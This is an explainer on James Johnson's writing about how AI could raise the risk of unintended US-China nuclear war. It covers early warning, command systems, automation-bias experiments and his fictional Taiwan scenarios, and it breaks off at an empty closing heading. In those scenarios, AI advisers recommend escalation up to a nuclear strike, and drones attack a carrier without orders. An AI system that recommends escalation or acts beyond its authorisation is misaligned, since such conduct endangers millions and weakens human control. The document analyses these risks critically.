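# James Johnson on AI, Autonomy and Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation

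## What does James Johnson's 2022 essay argue?

James Johnson's *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* is a short essay on how artificial intelligence might affect the chance of nuclear war, above all between the United States and China. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and strategy, published it on 29 July 2022. Johnson mainly argues that AI on its own is unlikely to change strategy much, and that the danger lies in combining it with other advanced weapons. These weapons are already destabilising, and AI makes them more so by speeding up war and leaving leaders less time to decide.

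Johnson's argument does not require anyone to hand a launch decision to a computer. Humans still make the decision, but in worse conditions. Many people expect a different danger, that a machine will take control of the missiles. Johnson had already complained about this expectation in his 2020 Washington Quarterly article *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, where he blamed popular culture, particularly Skynet, the computer system in the Terminator films.

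Johnson worked in finance for 20 years before becoming an academic, according to *OE in high places*, a profile by Queen Elizabeth's School, Barnet. He was a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen when the essay appeared. According to the university, he now directs strategic studies there and advises the US Department of Defense and NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, among others.

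The essay is one of several works by Johnson that share much of their wording. The 2020 article states the thesis in almost the same words, but adds that the weapons in question are advanced conventional ones, especially those that can threaten nuclear forces. The essay is a popular version of the theory and leaves out most of it. The scholarly version is Johnson's *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021), which went online nine months before the essay. Johnson's book, *AI and the Bomb* (2023), came the year after the essay. One of its chapters has much the same title as the 2021 article, and it opens with the same fictional US-China war that takes up a good part of the essay, as Arms Control Today noted in the review *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023).

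### Basic terms

A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles provide this capability because they are hard to find. Once both sides in the Cold War had such forces, any nuclear exchange would have been "mutual suicide", in the Hoover Institution's phrase.

Counterforce means attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces or the systems that support them, with nuclear or conventional weapons. Examples include a precision missile strike on a launcher and a cyberattack on the network that carries launch orders. As one side's counterforce improves, the other can rely less on its second strike. A government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons has a reason to fire them first, which strategists call use-it-or-lose-it pressure.

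Early warning systems use satellites, radars and analysis to detect and assess possible attacks. They can detect an attack that isn't happening (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Johnson noted in 2020 that China doubts its sensors would catch a disarming American strike and has therefore prioritized avoiding false negatives.

Nuclear command and control covers the people, procedures and communications through which a state orders, uses or withholds nuclear weapons. It must meet what specialists call the "always-never" criteria, which require that the weapons always be ready when a legitimate authority gives the order and never be used by accident or without authority.

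Escalation, in the RAND Corporation definition that Johnson adopts in the 2021 article, is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Much therefore depends on what each side believes. Johnson divides unintentional escalation into three kinds:

- Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state takes a step it considers harmless or limited, and the other side sees a serious threshold crossed. NATO might reinforce Eastern Europe to deter an attack, for example, and Moscow might take this for preparation of an offensive.
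- Accidental escalation comes from a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives the example of a technical fault in an early-warning system.
- Catalytic escalation occurs when a third party's action sets two nuclear-armed states against each other. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, also by Johnson, opens with a mild real case. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan had them too. Israel's defence ministry then exposed the report as fiction.

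These kinds overlap, as Johnson concedes. If hackers attack a state's nuclear communications while posing as its rival, and the victim concludes that a first strike is coming, the crisis results from both the third party's attack and the victim's misreading of it. A leader might also deliberately order a nuclear strike because of a false alarm, so "intentional" and "unintentional" are not strict opposites either.

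None of the three terms occurs in the 2022 essay. Johnson never uses the word "inadvertent" there, although his concern is recognisably the same. The concept comes from the 2021 article and the book.

### Early warning and surveillance

The essay has three parts: a survey of what AI might do in and around nuclear forces, a fictional war over Taiwan, and three closing principles for managing nuclear weapons. The survey covers four areas, and SIPRI had already examined much of the same material in a June 2020 report. Johnson presents the survey as an extrapolation from present trends and phrases most of its claims with "could" or "might". The survey is also much more favorable to AI than the essay's thesis would suggest.

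Johnson expects machine learning to help with early warning and surveillance in three ways. Drones could patrol longer in places too dangerous for crews, such as the deep sea or heavily defended coasts, process data on the spot, and alert commanders to events such as the movement of a mobile missile launcher. Algorithms could search large bodies of secret and public intelligence for correlations, even where the sources conflict or have been tampered with. Commanders could then use the results to anticipate an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike.

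According to Johnson, this gives a better picture of events and so "more time to make informed decisions", which could be stabilising. That is a large concession in an essay whose thesis is that AI reduces the time for decisions. In the 2021 article he went further, arguing that better identification of targets might prevent false alarms and that countries without the advanced sensors of the United States and Russia would gain most. China, for instance, might become better able to tell whether an incoming attack was nuclear or conventional.

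This part of the essay implies one destabilising effect, though Johnson does not name it. He writes that commanders who foresee a nuclear strike could also "more rapidly preempt" it. A system that helps one side strike first will do little to reassure the other.

In his 2020 article, Johnson also argued that machine-learning systems are brittle, meaning that they lack the common sense to cope with new situations, and that their reasoning is opaque. He thought too little human supervision would probably raise the risk of false alarms. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes such errors harder to catch. His historical example is VRYAN, a Soviet computer program meant to warn of an American first strike. Its input data were often biased, and its results reinforced the Kremlin's fear that Washington was seeking first-strike superiority. Johnson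 thought better intelligence was unlikely to calm a world of dissatisfied nuclear powers, because all sides would need equal access to it, shared confidence in its accuracy, and benign intentions.

In a later essay, *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023), Johnson acknowledges that AI tools seem at first to give commanders more time to deliberate, but he lists faster warfare and a shorter decision window among the drawbacks. The best way to reconcile these claims is probably to consider how the enemy uses the same tools. If a tool saves an analyst an hour, that hour is available for thought only if the enemy keeps to its old pace. The gain disappears if the enemy has the same tool and uses the hour to act. Johnson does not measure which effect is larger.

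### Nuclear command and control

Johnson wrote that AI was unlikely to have a "material impact" on nuclear command and control, because these systems had for decades used automation but not autonomy. An automated system follows fixed rules, while an autonomous one selects its own actions in situations its designers did not specify. Perimetr, the Soviet system for automatic nuclear retaliation that Western writers call the Dead Hand, shows how far automation went without modern AI.

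His reasons were partly technical. The algorithms behind complex autonomous systems were too unpredictable, too hard to explain and too vulnerable to cyberattack to run unsupervised where safety was critical. Experts and nuclear-armed states also broadly agreed that nobody should delegate launch decisions to AI in advance, even if the technology permitted it.

Human restraint, then, keeps this area stable more than anything AI does. Johnson did suggest in 2020 that AI in command systems might offset human failings such as groupthink, skewed judgement of risk and reluctance to abandon a failing course, but he called the effect at the strategic level uncertain.

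On the destabilising side, the essay calls the consensus "fragile". With several nuclear powers in competition, each may be tempted to move first. States least sure of their second strike have the most reason to automate retaliation, and in 2020 Johnson named China, North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps Russia. Commanders may also come to see AI as a cure for the weaknesses of human judgement, since people readily treat machines as human and let them do the thinking.

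Johnson ends this part by saying that the question is perhaps less whether nuclear-armed states will adopt AI in the nuclear enterprise than which of them will do so, when, and to what degree. This seems to conflict with the forecast of no material impact, unless the forecast concerns launch authority as it stood in 2022 and the later remark includes decision-support systems, which assess a situation and recommend actions to a human who decides. His research has since moved toward decision support. *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026) deals with generative AI in nuclear crises. *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026) argues that flexible and doctrine-bound leaders will treat the same machine advice very differently.

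### Delivery systems

AI could make missiles, submarines and aircraft more accurate, better at navigating and better able to act without further instructions after launch. Johnson's example is China's DF-ZF, a hypersonic glide vehicle that separates from its rocket and manoeuvres towards the target at more than five times the speed of sound. It can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead.

Johnson argues that autonomous vehicles could be harder to disable because they do not need a data link to their operators, which an enemy could jam or hack. Unmanned submarines and aircraft could also stay on surveillance missions for long periods and better withstand countermeasures. These advantages might reduce a state's fear of decapitation, a strike that destroys its leadership or cuts the leadership off from its forces. Johnson thinks the effect would matter most between unequal rivals, and lists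 the United States and Russia, India and Pakistan, and the United States and China. Autonomy might thus strengthen deterrence by strengthening second-strike capability, and might even help states manage escalation once a crisis has begun.

Johnson again doesn't explicitly name a danger in the essay, but his earlier works describe two. In 2020 he pointed out that when a state uses AI to protect its own nuclear forces, a rival may see this as a threat to its ability to retaliate. Weapons such as the DF-ZF, which can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, also blur the line between conventional and nuclear war. The essay doesn't mention that if a vehicle needs no link to its operator, the operator may have no way to call it back.

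### Conventional counterforce

Johnson's thesis rests mainly on the longest part of the survey, which covers non-nuclear weapons. AI could help aircraft get through enemy defences and deliver precision munitions. It could also let drones, possibly in swarms, operate in defended airspace or deep water that commanders had considered too dangerous for crews. In the 2021 article Johnson is more direct about the possible targets, which include the nuclear-armed submarines and mobile missile launchers that a second strike depends on.

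AI would improve defences as well. Software has helped air and missile defences to recognise targets since the 1970s, but progress has been slow because the systems hold only a limited number of target signatures. Johnson suggests generative adversarial networks as a remedy. One neural network generates artificial data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data, until the artificial data is realistic enough to use for training and testing.

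The 2022 essay does not warn that better missile defences could be destabilising, but Johnson's 2021 article does. An attacker with good missile defences could destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons by conventional means and intercept any the enemy fired in return, so these defences add to the pressure on the enemy to use its weapons or lose them. Johnson argues that whether this plan would work matters less than whether the enemy believes it would.

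Johnson calls AI a "double-edged sword" in cyber operations because it strengthens nuclear systems while giving adversaries more ways to attack them, including sabotaging missiles before launch. AI tools that spot unusual behaviour in a network or find flaws in its code could protect nuclear systems from intrusion and jamming. Attackers could use similar tools to find "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws the defender has not yet discovered or repaired. They could also feed realistic false data to military pattern-recognition systems such as the Pentagon's Project Maven.

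He also names some simpler benefits. Robots could guard nuclear sites against saboteurs, and the hardware exists in South Korea's Super Aegis II, a robotic sentry gun with a fully autonomous mode. AI might also let states verify arms control agreements without sending inspectors into sensitive facilities.

The detailed survey leaves out the most important step, when a government goes from fearing for its nuclear forces to firing them. Johnson illustrates that step in the essay with the Taiwan story. He explains it in the 2021 article, where he adapts the political scientist Barry Posen's work on how conventional wars turn nuclear.

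## How could AI lead to a nuclear war that neither side intended?

Johnson builds his answer on Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*. Posen identified three main causes of inadvertent escalation: the security dilemma, the fog of war and offensive military doctrine. In the 2021 article, Johnson considers how AI affects each one.

### Posen's three causes

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rivals less safe, so they respond, and everyone ends up more afraid. The problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell an offensive weapon from a defensive one. Johnson argues that nuclear-armed states value their nuclear forces so highly that they may feel threatened even by conventional weapons a rival built for defence. If they react by making threats or raising their alert level, the rival may not realise it provoked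 them and may mistake the reaction for aggression. These exchanges go faster in wartime, and Johnson expects AI to speed them up further.

The fog of war is the confusion of people who must act on partial and unreliable information. It makes a campaign harder to control and an enemy's purpose harder to read, and it increases the fear of surprise attack. Johnson grants that AI could reduce this confusion in early warning, but he also expects leaders to receive more information than they can check, some of it fabricated, and to rely on mental shortcuts. In his Modern War Institute essay, he notes that data from the US Navy's existing sensors already overwhelm it.

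Offensive doctrine calls for early strikes on an enemy's command centres, radars and air defences. These strikes are risky against a nuclear power because the targets may also serve its nuclear forces. AI makes such a doctrine more tempting by improving the conventional weapons it relies on. Johnson adds that some weaker powers, including Russia, North Korea and possibly China, have moved towards doctrines of limited nuclear use against an enemy with stronger conventional forces.

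Johnson describes how these causes work together using the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, which has 44 rungs from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. AI adds new rungs and shortcuts, and nobody has agreed where they belong on the ladder. For example, one government might place a cyberattack on its enemy's military network on a low rung, while the enemy places it on a very high one because it sends nuclear orders over that network.

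In the book, Johnson also describes an "AI-security dilemma". According to Arms Control Today, he argues that AI differs from earlier military technology in three ways. Breakthroughs may come so fast that states feel they must move first. A rival may misread peaceful activity, because civilian products such as commercial satellites also have military uses. And private companies drive much of the development, so governments must worry about firms they do not control as well as about each other.

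Johnson also argues in the book that AI could let states without nuclear weapons, or even private groups, start a catalytic war. His Modern War Institute essay describes a "double-sided" version, in which an attacker strikes both rivals and leads each to blame the other.

Arms Control Today's reviewer called Johnson's book the most important in recent years on preventing nuclear war and named no real faults. A 2024 review in Modern Diplomacy found it "extremely perceptive". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, advertised a talk by Johnson in its *Risky Business* and described his Cold War concepts as "tried-and-tested". Johnson is less confident in Cold War theory, and concludes that deterrence based on rational calculation looks increasingly hard to defend.

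According to the Arms Control Today review, Johnson uses "AI" as shorthand for a group of technologies that includes cyber operations, satellites, GPS and 3D printing. The reviewer doesn't treat this as a weakness, but it makes it hard to say how much of the danger comes from AI.

### Compressed time

Suppose two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war. Each uses AI to find targets and choose responses faster, because each fears losing to a quicker enemy. Attacks that once came days apart now come hours apart. Leaders have less time to work out what the enemy meant by the last attack, and an offer to stop may arrive after the next attack has begun.

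In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, describes how a conventional war made worse in this way might become nuclear. He writes that a government may fear losing so quickly that it never gets to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. It may then adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any have landed. Or it may give field commanders advance authority to fire nuclear weapons. Under either policy, a mistake that leaders in a slower crisis would have had time to correct could end in a launch.

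Conventional war has already become faster. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that US commanders in the 2026 war with Iran reportedly used AI to get in minutes targeting information that had once taken hours or days. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so that war offers little evidence of how a nuclear-armed opponent would respond to such speed.

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), an AI Frontiers commentary, estimates that leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify a missile attack and choose a response. Hypersonic gliders could cut this to under ten minutes. They fly little faster than ballistic missiles, but AI helps them steer around sensors, so the defender detects them later. The commentary adds that hurried leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, US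 officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and had time to reject them.

Horowitz objects that faster detection could give leaders more time, which Johnson also accepts, and that nuclear powers already plan for rapid conventional defeat, so a faster war need not undermine deterrence. The second objection is persuasive for a state whose nuclear forces would be safe even if it lost the conventional war, but Horowitz makes an exception for states whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems. Much of the risk then depends on whether governments choose to loosen their launch rules in response to faster war, since the technology doesn't require it.

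AI Frontiers objects more broadly that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, regardless of what machines can do. Politicians do not hand over the most important decision of their lives, and autocrats are even less willing to share power. There is also no data from which an AI could learn to fight a nuclear war, and an enemy could manipulate its inputs.

This is a good argument against the fear that a machine will launch missiles by itself, but Johnson agrees with it. The AI Frontiers commentary even quotes a sentence from an unnamed study, about AI having little effect on nuclear command and control, that is almost identical to one in Johnson's essay. It then argues that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, misperception and shorter decision times. Its main disagreement with Johnson is about how AI advice would affect leaders. AI Frontiers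 doubts that they would follow a machine against their own judgement, whereas Johnson worries that the machine will already have shaped that judgement.

### False warnings

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. His superiors might still have decided not to retaliate, but they would have been making that decision after an officer had confirmed the attack.

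Machine learning, which Oko did not use, could make such errors more likely. Because there are no large datasets on real nuclear attacks, designers would have to train a system on simulated ones, and it might fail on something the simulations left out. An enemy or a third party could also feed it false signals. Before any alarm sounded, disinformation could persuade leaders that an attack was likely. And an operator with automation bias might pass the alarm on, unlike Petrov.

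How much a leader should believe an alarm depends partly on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Suppose also that leaders put the chance of an attack on a given day at 1 in 100,000. At these rates, there would be 100 attacks in ten million days. The system would detect 99 of them and give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

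Now suppose there is a crisis, and leaders put the chance of attack that day at 1 in 1,000. Over ten million such days, the system would detect 9,900 attacks and still give about 1,000 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms would be real. Leaders who would have dismissed an alarm in a quiet week would now have good reason to believe the same signal from the same sensors.

Johnson pays close attention to crisis rhetoric because threats, like troop movements and fabricated videos, raise leaders' initial estimate of the chance of an attack. If the threats are a bluff, the true chance may have hardly changed, and leaders will be far too confident that an alarm is real. Johnson's example of dangerous rhetoric is the 2017 exchange of threats between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un, which also made it harder for Kim to back down. At the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States took seriously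 a false report of an imminent Soviet attack.

A crisis could also make the system less reliable, because armed forces would behave in ways that rarely appear in its data. If false alarms became ten times as common in the example, an alarm during the crisis would be right only about half the time. Nobody could know the true figures in advance, because measuring how often the system detects nuclear attacks would require real attacks.

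Horowitz objects mainly that militaries want their systems to work. They test equipment carefully, and their leaders want to keep control over nuclear use, so they have little reason to deploy an unreliable warning system or remove people from the process. He also expects automation bias to fall with experience, because people first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and eventually about as much as it deserves. A little distrust might even be useful in missile warning.

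Experiments give this some support. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

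People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of changing an answer on AI advice was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake, and these figures measure reliance on AI more than automation bias.

In a newer test in May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets training to be officers at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, and the civilians in 9.0%, counting trials in which the advice was right. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as performance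 during practice.

Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. But they rejected good advice about as often as the civilians did, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%. Some of these refusals may reflect confidence in a first answer more than distrust of AI. Rejecting a machine's judgment can be disastrous too. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew overrode it and shot the airliner down.

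The cadet study suggests that training may help, but it doesn't prove this, since cadets differ from civilians in other ways and the two surveys took place three years apart. It is also weak evidence of how a watch officer would act in a nuclear crisis, because the participants could learn from feedback during practice, while an officer may serve an entire career without seeing a real attack. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Horowitz is probably right that militaries will insist on reliable systems, but officers may find it hardest to doubt a system that is almost never wrong, even when it fails.

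### Threatened second-strike forces

A government may also use its nuclear weapons because it expects to lose them. Drones could watch mobile missile launchers for long periods, and sensors in narrow sea passages could detect submarines heading out to the ocean. AI could combine this data quickly enough to follow the targets almost in real time. A rival that knows of or suspects such a system will be less confident that it could retaliate after a first strike.

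Then a conventional war begins, and one side attacks radars, air defences and command centres to win it. Some of those targets also serve the enemy's nuclear weapons, because its nuclear and conventional forces share bases, sensors or communications (known as entanglement). The enemy cannot tell whether it is losing a conventional battle or seeing the start of an attempt to disarm it. It may move its launchers out of their bases to protect them, which looks to the attacker like preparation for a launch. Each side now has a reason to strike first, and the weaker one is under pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them.

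Johnson thinks a war between the United States and China would risk unintended nuclear escalation because American planners favour attacks on command systems, China mixes its nuclear and conventional missile forces, and both countries prefer to use cyberweapons early. He also draws on prospect theory, the psychological theory that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A leadership that expected to lose Taiwan, or its own hold on power, might take risks it would otherwise consider mad.

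As with missile defences, the threatened side's belief matters more than the attacker's real capability. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate figures, and compares this with the Cold War "missile gap". AI Frontiers makes the same comparison, noting that Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles and that this belief helped bring about the Cuban Missile Crisis. Overestimates of AI may be harder to correct than overestimates of missiles, because a government can count missiles but can't easily measure the quality of a rival's software.

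Horowitz doubts that AI will make second-strike forces so vulnerable. Besides finding all the launchers across a large country at once, an attacker must send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they move, while the enemy tries to hide them. Submarines are even harder to target because underwater drones have limited power and cannot communicate easily, and watching even the known sea passages would take an enormous number of sensors. Because so much could go wrong, an attacker would probably hesitate to strike.

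This is a strong objection to the claim that a disarming strike would succeed, but it is weaker against Johnson's argument, because the threatened government can't see its enemy hesitating. Still, a navy that knows how hard submarines are to track has some reason to stay calm. Horowitz also accepts that the risk would grow if AI, batteries and communications improved faster than most experts expect.

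Horowitz argues more broadly that states confident in their second strike have little reason to automate in dangerous ways. They can wait for confirmation of an attack, so they gain little from a faster but less reliable system. He presents this as a theoretical prediction, since there is hardly any evidence yet on how states will use AI in nuclear forces. Like Johnson, he expects states unsure of their second strike to be more tempted, and he thinks the same logic may explain Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons.

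This is reassuring about the United States, but it also partly supports Johnson's argument. If AI-aided tracking makes a country less sure of its second strike, Horowitz's reasoning implies that the country will be more willing to automate its warning and response. It would then rely on a less trustworthy alarm and have more reason to act on it quickly.

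## What happens in the essay's "flash war", and what does it show?

The middle of the 2022 essay tells a short story in which the United States and China inadvertently start a nuclear war over Taiwan. Johnson calls it a "flash war", a conflict that escalates faster than the people in charge can understand or stop it. A computer recommends using nuclear weapons only 85 minutes after a collision at sea.

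In the story, tension has grown since President Tsai Ing-wen won a third term in 2024, and leaders in Washington and Beijing demand the newest military AI at once. The United States fields a prototype, the Strategic Prediction & Recommendation System (SPRS), before it has finished testing it. China fears falling behind and fields its own Strategic & Intelligence Advisory System (SIAS). Both are decision-support systems, so humans still make the decisions. On 13 June 2025 Tsai receives a delegation of US officials. The next morning goes as follows:

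- 06:30: A Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with and sinks an unmanned Chinese vessel that is gathering intelligence in Taiwan's waters.
- 06:50: Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations have pushed the incident past the threshold Beijing had set in advance, and Beijing can no longer contain it.
- 07:15: Hackers are attacking US Indo-Pacific Command and Taiwan's military networks. China moves its anti-satellite weapons defensively, its army's automated logistics systems start up, and its mobile nuclear launchers make suspicious movements.
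- 07:20: SPRS classifies all this as an impending major threat and recommends a powerful show of force.
- 07:25: The White House authorises an autonomous strategic bomber to fly over the Taiwan Strait.
- 07:35: SIAS alerts Beijing to heavier communications traffic between Indo-Pacific Command and the Pentagon.
- 07:40: SIAS raises its threat level for a pre-emptive American strike.
- 07:45: SIAS advises a limited pre-emptive attack with conventional weapons on US forces in the Pacific, including the air base on Guam.
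- 07:50: Chinese military leaders, who fear that the Americans are about to disarm them, authorise the attack. SIAS has already planned it.
- 07:55: SPRS warns Washington of the attack and recommends an immediate limited nuclear strike to make Beijing call it off.

A limited nuclear exchange kills millions of people before the two sides agree to stop. Investigators take some comfort in knowing that neither side used fully autonomous weapons. But the designers cannot fully explain the systems' advice, and nobody kept the logs that might have helped. Johnson ends the story by asking whether AI caused the war, and doesn't answer.

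### What causes the war

Most of what the two systems detect in the story is real, but they misinterpret it. No weapon fires itself, and no sensor reports a missile that isn't there. China moves its launchers in reaction to the collision, and SPRS interprets this reaction as preparation for an attack. SIAS interprets increased communication between Indo-Pacific Command and the Pentagon the same way, though the American response would naturally cause that increase.

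The last warning from SPRS is correct, since Chinese leaders had approved the strike five minutes earlier. But they approved it partly out of alarm that SPRS's earlier advice had helped cause. An engineer who checked only whether warnings came true would count this one as a success. Better sensors would not have helped, because they would have detected the same real preparations.

Humans take about five minutes over each decision Johnson describes. The White House approves the bomber flight five minutes after SPRS recommends a show of force, and Chinese military leaders approve the attack five minutes after SIAS suggests it. Johnson notes that the Chinese leaders rely more and more on SIAS, which hints at automation bias. However, he leaves out the most important decision, the one to launch a nuclear strike. The story opens by saying that political leaders in both capitals authorised the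 nuclear exchange, but the timeline stops at the recommendation and never shows who in Washington agreed, how long they took, or why they preferred a nuclear strike to a conventional one before any Chinese weapon had landed. Critics who doubt that leaders would follow a machine against their own judgement would object to this step.

Hasty leaders could take many of the other steps without AI. Ships also collide without it, and sinking a crewed vessel would have been a worse provocation. Governments used bomber flights as signals long before AI, and a human analyst could easily draw alarming conclusions from cyberattacks and moving launchers. Johnson later cited a 2022 wargame by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which found that a war over Taiwan could quickly spiral out of control as each side unknowingly crossed the other's red lines.

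AI mainly speeds up the crisis. Bots inflame the dispute within 20 minutes, SPRS assesses events in several domains within five minutes, and SIAS has an attack ready when the generals want one. Without these tools, the same sequence might take days, and someone might contact the other government in that time. But some of the speed is hard to believe. A bomber from Guam would need about three hours to reach the Taiwan Strait, so unless one was already in the air nearby, SPRS would recommend a nuclear strike long before China saw the show of force.

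The story also has two plainer flaws. The United States fields SPRS for "non-lethal activities" such as logistics and energy management, yet the system recommends a nuclear strike. Johnson may have meant that officials in a crisis use a tool beyond its intended purpose, which is a realistic danger, but the story does not describe anyone doing so. The dates also conflict. The war lasts "only a matter of hours", but the collision happens on 14 June and leaders authorise the exchange on the morning of 12 December 2025.

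### The real 2024 and 2025

Tsai could not have won a third term, because Taiwan limits its presidents to two. Her vice-president, Lai Ching-te, won the January 2024 election with about 40% of the vote. Their party won a third consecutive presidential term but lost its majority in the legislature, so the story's "sweeping victory" did not happen either. China continued its military drills around Taiwan in 2025, and the year ended without a war between China and the United States.

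Johnson presented the story as a fictional illustration of how AI might intensify a crisis, not as a forecast for 2025, so the absence of such a war that year doesn't refute it. To refute it, a critic would need to show that one of its steps would not lead to the next. But the story can't show how likely such a war is, and Johnson gives no estimate.

### The 2030 version

*Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) moves the flash war to 2030 and changes little else. The June and December dates still conflict. Lai replaces Tsai and wins an election in early 2030, although Taiwan's presidential elections are due in 2028 and 2032.

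The article adds a list of assumptions, the most important being that both countries have put AI-powered strategic decision-making technology into their nuclear command networks. Two years earlier, Johnson had thought AI unlikely to have a material impact there. The new assumption helps explain why an AI system would give nuclear advice, but the article still describes SPRS as a tool for non-lethal work. As evidence of American plans, Johnson quotes a promise of "advanced" decision support from the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. He added the words about AI to that quotation himself, in square brackets.

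Johnson uses the scenario to challenge a common interpretation of the "stability–instability paradox", an idea the political scientist Glenn Snyder developed in the 1960s. If two rivals both have a secure second strike, neither has much reason to start an all-out nuclear war. For the same reason, both may feel freer to fight small wars. Many strategists conclude that nuclear stalemate will keep a small war small, a view Johnson calls the red-line model.

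Johnson prefers the "brinkmanship model", in which states start small confrontations because they might escalate out of control. Each state hopes the other will back down first out of fear. The strategist Thomas Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". The threat works only if the danger is real, so nuclear stalemate cannot reliably limit escalation. He argues that AI makes stalemate even less reliable as a limit by making war faster and more confusing.

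Johnson also disputes the idea that better warning systems would make crises safer. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that better brakes would not make a game of chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster until it was as frightening as before. Johnson expects governments to use AI in the same way, by taking more risks. That seems plausible for leaders who deliberately use danger to win concessions. But a government that only wants to avoid war has no reason to take more risks, and would keep the extra safety.

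The article's second scenario also takes place in 2030. An ailing Xi Jinping invades Taiwan to secure his legacy. Stealth fighters and semi-autonomous drones destroy the island's air defences, and China imposes a blockade. Some of the drones then receive a distress signal from Chinese underwater vehicles that have met an American carrier group. The drones are low on power and out of contact with their controllers, so they decide by themselves to attack, and a swarm disables the carrier USS Ronald Reagan.

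The Pentagon responds by sending a B-21 bomber, with drones and an AI co-pilot nicknamed R2-D2, on a limited conventional strike against the Yulin naval base, where China keeps its nuclear-armed submarines. Beijing concludes that the Americans are trying to destroy its deterrent and attacks US forces in Japan and Guam with conventional weapons. It also explodes a nuclear device high above the ocean near Hawaii to disable electronics on ships and aircraft with an electromagnetic pulse. Both sides intend their actions to be proportionate, but neither manages to convey this to the other.

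This scenario fits Johnson's theory better than the flash war does. A conventional attack threatens nuclear forces, as in Barry Posen's account of inadvertent escalation, so China has a recognisable motive for crossing the nuclear threshold. AI also contributes something other than human haste, because the drones attack the carrier without orders. Even so, people choose to bomb a nuclear submarine base and to explode the nuclear device as a signal. Johnson's hypothesis for the scenario concerns "unintentional nuclear use", which describes this deliberate explosion poorly.

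### Fiction as a method

Johnson turned to fiction because there is so little evidence. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and no two nuclear powers have fought an AI-enabled war. In his 2023 essay on brinkmanship, Johnson admitted that his arguments were "mostly deductive" and suggested that imaginative but falsifiable scenarios could help fill the gap. The 2024 article sets out what a good scenario needs:

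- The technology and its use are feasible technically, politically and operationally.
- The author considers other possible outcomes and unexpected events.
- Earlier events constrain later ones.
- The author states the assumptions and defines the causes clearly.
- The hypothesis is falsifiable and goes beyond claiming that something holds "all other things being equal".

The flash war does well on the third requirement, because each decision narrows the choices that follow. The 2030 version also states its assumptions, which the 2022 version did not. The scenario is only partly feasible. Software that recommends military actions is easy to imagine, but the non-lethal system that gives nuclear advice is not convincing in operational terms, and both versions get the elections wrong. Johnson deals with other outcomes mainly in a footnote, where he grants that commanders might gain time and avert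 the war, but says he lacks the space to explore this.

The flash war fails the last requirement of Johnson's test because its hypothesis is that AI in nuclear systems makes unintentional nuclear use more likely "all things being equal", a qualification the test rules out. Johnson accepts that scenarios of this kind use hypotheses that cannot be falsified. He also admits that they rarely consider how a war would end, can become contrived, may reflect the biases of a national security community, and tend to treat new technology as if it were magic.

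Given these limits, Johnson claims too much when he finds that the scenarios support the brinkmanship model. He wrote the ending, so it cannot be evidence of what would happen. Planners can still use the story to see how advice that looks reasonable at each step could lead to disaster, and to argue about particular steps. Experiments could test one of these steps by checking whether AI systems in a crisis recommend escalation as readily as SPRS and SIAS do.

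### Do AI advisers escalate?

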